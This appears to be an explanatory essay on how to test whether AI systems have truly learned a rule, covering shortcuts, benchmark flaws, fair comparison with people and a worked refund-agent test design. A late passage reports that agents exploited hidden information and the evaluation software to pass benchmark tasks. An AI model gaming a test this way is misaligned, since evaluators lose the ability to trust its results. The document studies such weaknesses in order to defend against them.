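*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) applies the same calculation to spot checks of AI-generated documents. A checker samples a few claims and passes the document if all of them have support. Suppose half the documents are reliable, the others contain two false claims each, and the checker samples three claims. An unreliable document with ten claims passes 47% of the time, so a document that passes has a 68% chance of being reliable. An unreliable document with 100 claims, two of them false, passes 94% of the time, and the chance that a passing document is reliable falls to 52%. Random tests have the same weakness when a shortcut fails only in rare cases, as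 with the sliding-tile model.

A careful test can rule out one shortcut and still miss the one being used. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans also succeeded when the trainer was absent, and an official study concluded that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then had people ask questions they could not answer themselves, and Hans failed. The horse had been watching the questioner's face to know when to stop tapping. Testing Hans without his trainer could not have revealed this, because any questioner who knew the answer gave the same signals.

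### What each kind of test can get wrong

The tests in the table bear on different senses of having a rule (accord, statement or process), and each can mislead in both directions.

| Test | Sense of having the rule | How it can wrongly credit a learner | How it can wrongly deny a learner the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on similar cases | Accord, within a narrow range | A shortcut works on every case, as running right did in CoinRun. | Something masks the rule, as memorised answers did in networks learning modular addition. |
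| Transfer test | Accord, over a broader range | A different shortcut also passes, as "turn everything on" does with the lamp. | The learner knows the rule but does not apply it, as in the allergy task. |
| Removing an input | Process: what information the learner uses | The learner seems to need the input but fails only because the altered task is strange. | Another source supplies the same information, as the list of actions did in ALFWorld. |
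| Asking for the rule | Statement | The learner describes a method it did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. | The question misses what the learner knows, as the sugar factory questionnaires may have done. |
| Supplying the rule | Process: whether the learner can carry out the rule | The text also supplies the steps, as some hints did in the visual puzzles. | The learner runs out of room to reason, as Qwen did in the path puzzles. |
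| Reconstructing internals | Process | The network contains information that hardly affects its answers, as with the digits and vehicles. | The learner has a correct rule that researchers did not think to look for, as could happen with orbits. |
| Replaying an agent's record | Accord, on moves already made | No recorded move tests part of the rule, as with the paint poured to the left. | The agent writes its rule down less accurately than it plays. |

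Using two tests helps most when their errors have different causes. A learner with a lucky shortcut may pass a transfer test but will probably state the wrong rule, while a learner that can only recite the rule will fail the transfer test. Suppose 90% of learners that have learned the rule pass each test, as do 10% of those that haven't. If the results are independent within each group, passing both tests raises the probability that a learner has learned the rule from 50% to about 99%. The second test adds nothing if the same shortcut is enough to pass both.

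Some failures have nothing to do with the learner. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that when every agent fails a task, the cause may be missing information, the software environment, the harness or the program that marks the answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the benchmark's official solutions without searching for them. Scores on this benchmark could therefore be too low because of faulty tests, or too high because models reproduced official solutions.

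### When an unintended rule works

Beger and colleagues do not count the unintended rules in their ConceptARC experiment as incorrect. They add that reasoning in ways people don't can be desirable in AI, as in the search for new patterns in protein sequences. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a strategy can't be general if it differs from a person's.

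Unintended rules are a problem because they often depend on details of the test. Beger and colleagues counted words in the rules that accompanied correct answers. People were more likely to mention objects and shapes, and models were more likely to mention cells, rows and values. The researchers chose the words by hand and call the analysis preliminary. Still, a rule about objects could apply outside the puzzles, unlike a rule about colour codes. Even within the puzzles, o3 was wrong more often when it stated an unintended rule.

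Both sides are right about different cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add two-digit numbers the way schools teach, but it can get the same answers, so its method is not a failure. A rule that sorts colours by their code numbers gives different answers once someone renumbers the colours. Whether that is a failure depends on the claim being tested. It would count against the claim that a model has grasped the idea of "middle", but not against the claim that it solves puzzles that use the standard colour numbers.

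### Comparing people and machines on equal terms

A machine may do worse than a person because it faces an obstacle that the person doesn't. Firestone describes three ways to deal with this, each with an experiment in which a difference between people and image classifiers shrank.

One way to test a machine is to give it a human limitation. Changes too small for people to see can make a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. When researchers tried to fool networks that viewed the picture through a model of the human retina, the changes that worked added doglike features. People who saw the altered picture briefly also took it for a dog.

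Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. A network had labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it could answer only from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

The third way is to adapt the task to people and networks separately. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on those patches, but it dropped sharply, as people's had, on patches chosen to suit networks.

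Firestone also gives an example of a difference that remained. Nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which is easy for people. He took this as a sign of a deep difference. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, questioned the related conclusion that networks need feedback connections for this kind of visual reasoning. A fair comparison can show that particular networks lack an ability without showing that all networks of that type must.

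Millière and Rathkopf find similar problems in tests of language models. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Designing a fair test is harder when researchers disagree about which skills are part of the ability being tested. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then set the puzzles in an alphabet with some letters out of order. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles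 required counting through the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to keep count too, but Millière and Rathkopf note that people can look back at the alphabet.

Testing the models with a tool would show whether counting was the obstacle. Which result to report depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its tools. The same choice arises with GPT-6 Astra, whose score in ARC Prize's games depended heavily on the harness. For comparisons between models and people, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving both the same trials and recruiting people who are new to the task.

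### Whether people set the right standard

People controlled the sugar factory and built fast wheels without learning the rules, so it may seem unfair to require more of a machine. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a critic who expects nearly perfect grammar from a network but disregards people's mistakes.

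Benchmarks can also misrepresent people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks. Each question had one official answer, and people agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. They agreed 45% of the time when asked whether a remark was supportive, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level AI, which scores as well as people, from human-like AI, which also shares people's uncertainty and patterns of error. They argue that people's answers are the right standard for subjective matters such as humour. For tasks with a correct answer, such as proving theorems, imitating human errors could do harm.

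Others doubt that people should be the standard. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that criticises the continuing influence of asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) bases its list of abilities on human psychology, but expects that some human processes will not matter for machines and that machines will have some that people lack. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point but not as a requirement.

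When the question is whether a learner has a rule, both people and machines should be measured against the rule itself. Human results are still useful for checking the test. If people who clearly know the rule also fail, the test probably measures something else.

### Whether competence is more than broad performance

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A sceptic could reply that a machine that succeeds in every condition anyone cares about has all the competence worth testing for. This view gains support from the theorems showing that agents that succeed widely enough must contain information about how their world works. It also suits specialised systems. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites José Hernández-Orallo, who argues that testers should evaluate such systems on their tasks and more general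 systems on their abilities.

The opposing view goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that a system could produce humanlike answers without real thinking. Another objection to the sceptic is practical: no tester can cover a wide range completely. A task with ten features that can each take ten values has ten billion possible cases, and testing one per second would take more than 300 years. A tester who knows how a network adds two numbers has more reason to expect correct answers to untried sums than one who has only a list of past successes.

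The idea of competence also helps to explain failures that disappear with more processing. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can process a question repeatedly before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

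The sceptic can describe this as a difference in performance between two conditions. That description seems sufficient for practical purposes, provided it covers untested cases and better conditions as well as those in the test. Evidence about the process is then one way to predict performance in unmeasured cases. The two views still disagree about a table that lists the right answer for every possible case. Block's argument implies that such a table would not be thinking, but no test of its answers could show that.

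### Answers that anyone can check

A proof that a computer has checked can be trusted without testing whether the system that found it has generalised. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, so the proof is correct whether the system understood the subject or searched blindly. People need only confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Similarly, anyone can verify that 8,051 is 83 × 97 without knowing how someone found the factors. A correct proof does not show that the system will prove the next theorem, but a failed attempt does little harm because the checker rejects it.

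Most software does not have such a complete check, because tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers applied stronger tests to the same programs from 26 models, pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had, and the ranking of the models changed. Some incorrect programs had passed the original tests.

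How a system succeeds matters when it acts before anyone can check the result, or when it will meet conditions that no test covered. An agent that succeeds in all 300 test runs probably fails less than 1% of the time in the same conditions, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300. This estimate does not extend to conditions absent from the test, such as real roads, for a driving network tested only on recordings.

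### Testing a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns. The shop has many unwritten rules, so it wants to know whether the agent can learn one from 200 past decisions. Under this rule, the shop refunds an item if the warehouse finds it faulty, or if it comes back unopened within 30 days.

Two shortcuts fit nearly all the past decisions. Customers with faulty items usually attached a photo, so an agent could treat a photo as proof of a fault. Most returns within 30 days qualified for a refund, so an agent could approve all of those and refuse the rest. The test therefore needs returns for which the rule and the shortcuts give different answers.

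| Return | Rule | Photo shortcut | 30-day shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened, no photo, day 10 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Faulty, no photo, day 45 | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Opened but working, photo, day 45 | Refuse | Refund | Refuse |
| Opened but working, no photo, day 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |

The past decisions should include a few returns of the last three kinds, or the agent would have no fair chance to learn that the shortcuts are wrong. With two of each, either shortcut still matches 196 of the 200 decisions, so it would score about 98% on new returns with the same mix of kinds.

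The agent then handles 20 new returns of each kind, with different products, customers and page layouts, and must get at least 17 right in every group. An agent that has learned the rule but makes random errors in 5% of cases will pass all four groups about 94% of the time. An agent that guesses on one group will pass that group less than once in 700 tests. If the shop starts with a 50% chance that the agent has learned the rule, and thinks that 10% of agents with some other shortcut would pass, a pass raises that chance to about 90%.

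Next, the shop takes opened returns and changes only the warehouse's finding from "faulty" to "working". The agent should now refuse the refunds it previously granted. It should also state its rule in a separate copy of the conversation. Two people who do not know the agent's score should grade the rule and check whether following it would have led to the agent's actual decisions.

If the agent fails, the shop can repeat the test with new returns, giving one copy of the agent the rule and another copy general advice of the same length. If only the copy with the rule succeeds, the shop can solve the problem by writing its rules down. If both fail, the agent may be unable to use the rule, or the software may be at fault, so someone should read the failed runs.

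The people who design a test may overlook a shortcut, so someone else should test for shortcuts too. Mitchell gives an example from psychology. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. A second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, babies chose each puppet equally often. The first study's lead author replied that the new scenes might have obscured the climber's goal. In 2024, a larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

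The agent must also be unable to reach the answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends isolating the marking software, generating secret cases for every run and preventing agents from reusing anything left from earlier runs. Most of the weaknesses it found in one benchmark came from hidden information that agents could reach or from the evaluation software. Some agents solved the affected tasks honestly, but the paper argues that this does not make the test valid, because another agent might exploit the weaknesses.

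Finally, the shop should settle the test's details before the first run. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used a simulation to test whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, as it sways people's. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from a strong humanlike effect to a strong opposite one. A researcher who reported only some versions could have supported either conclusion.

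| To fix in advance | Choice for the refund test |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent applies this rule to ordinary products, including unusual combinations of photo, date and condition. |
| System | The exact model version, full prompt, tools, memory and date of access |
| Limits | One attempt per return, at most 30 actions |
| Scoring | The decision in the shop's records, not the agent's description of it |
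| Exclusions | Only runs in which the shop's own software crashes. A refusal to decide counts as an error. |
| Passing mark | At least 17 of 20 in every group |
| Earlier trials | The number of models and prompts tried while designing the test |

The shop can publish this plan with a date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether developers published their plan before they built the evaluation, so that they could not fit the claim to the results. A plan can also cover models that do not exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried their experiment on 14 existing models, registered the final version on March 25, 2026, and used the first suitable model released afterwards for the real test.

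The shop should recheck the test whenever it changes the harness or the scoring, and rerun it whenever it changes the model. If the shop starts selling gift cards, the earlier pass will not cover them, and staff should decide gift card returns until the agent has passed a test that includes them.
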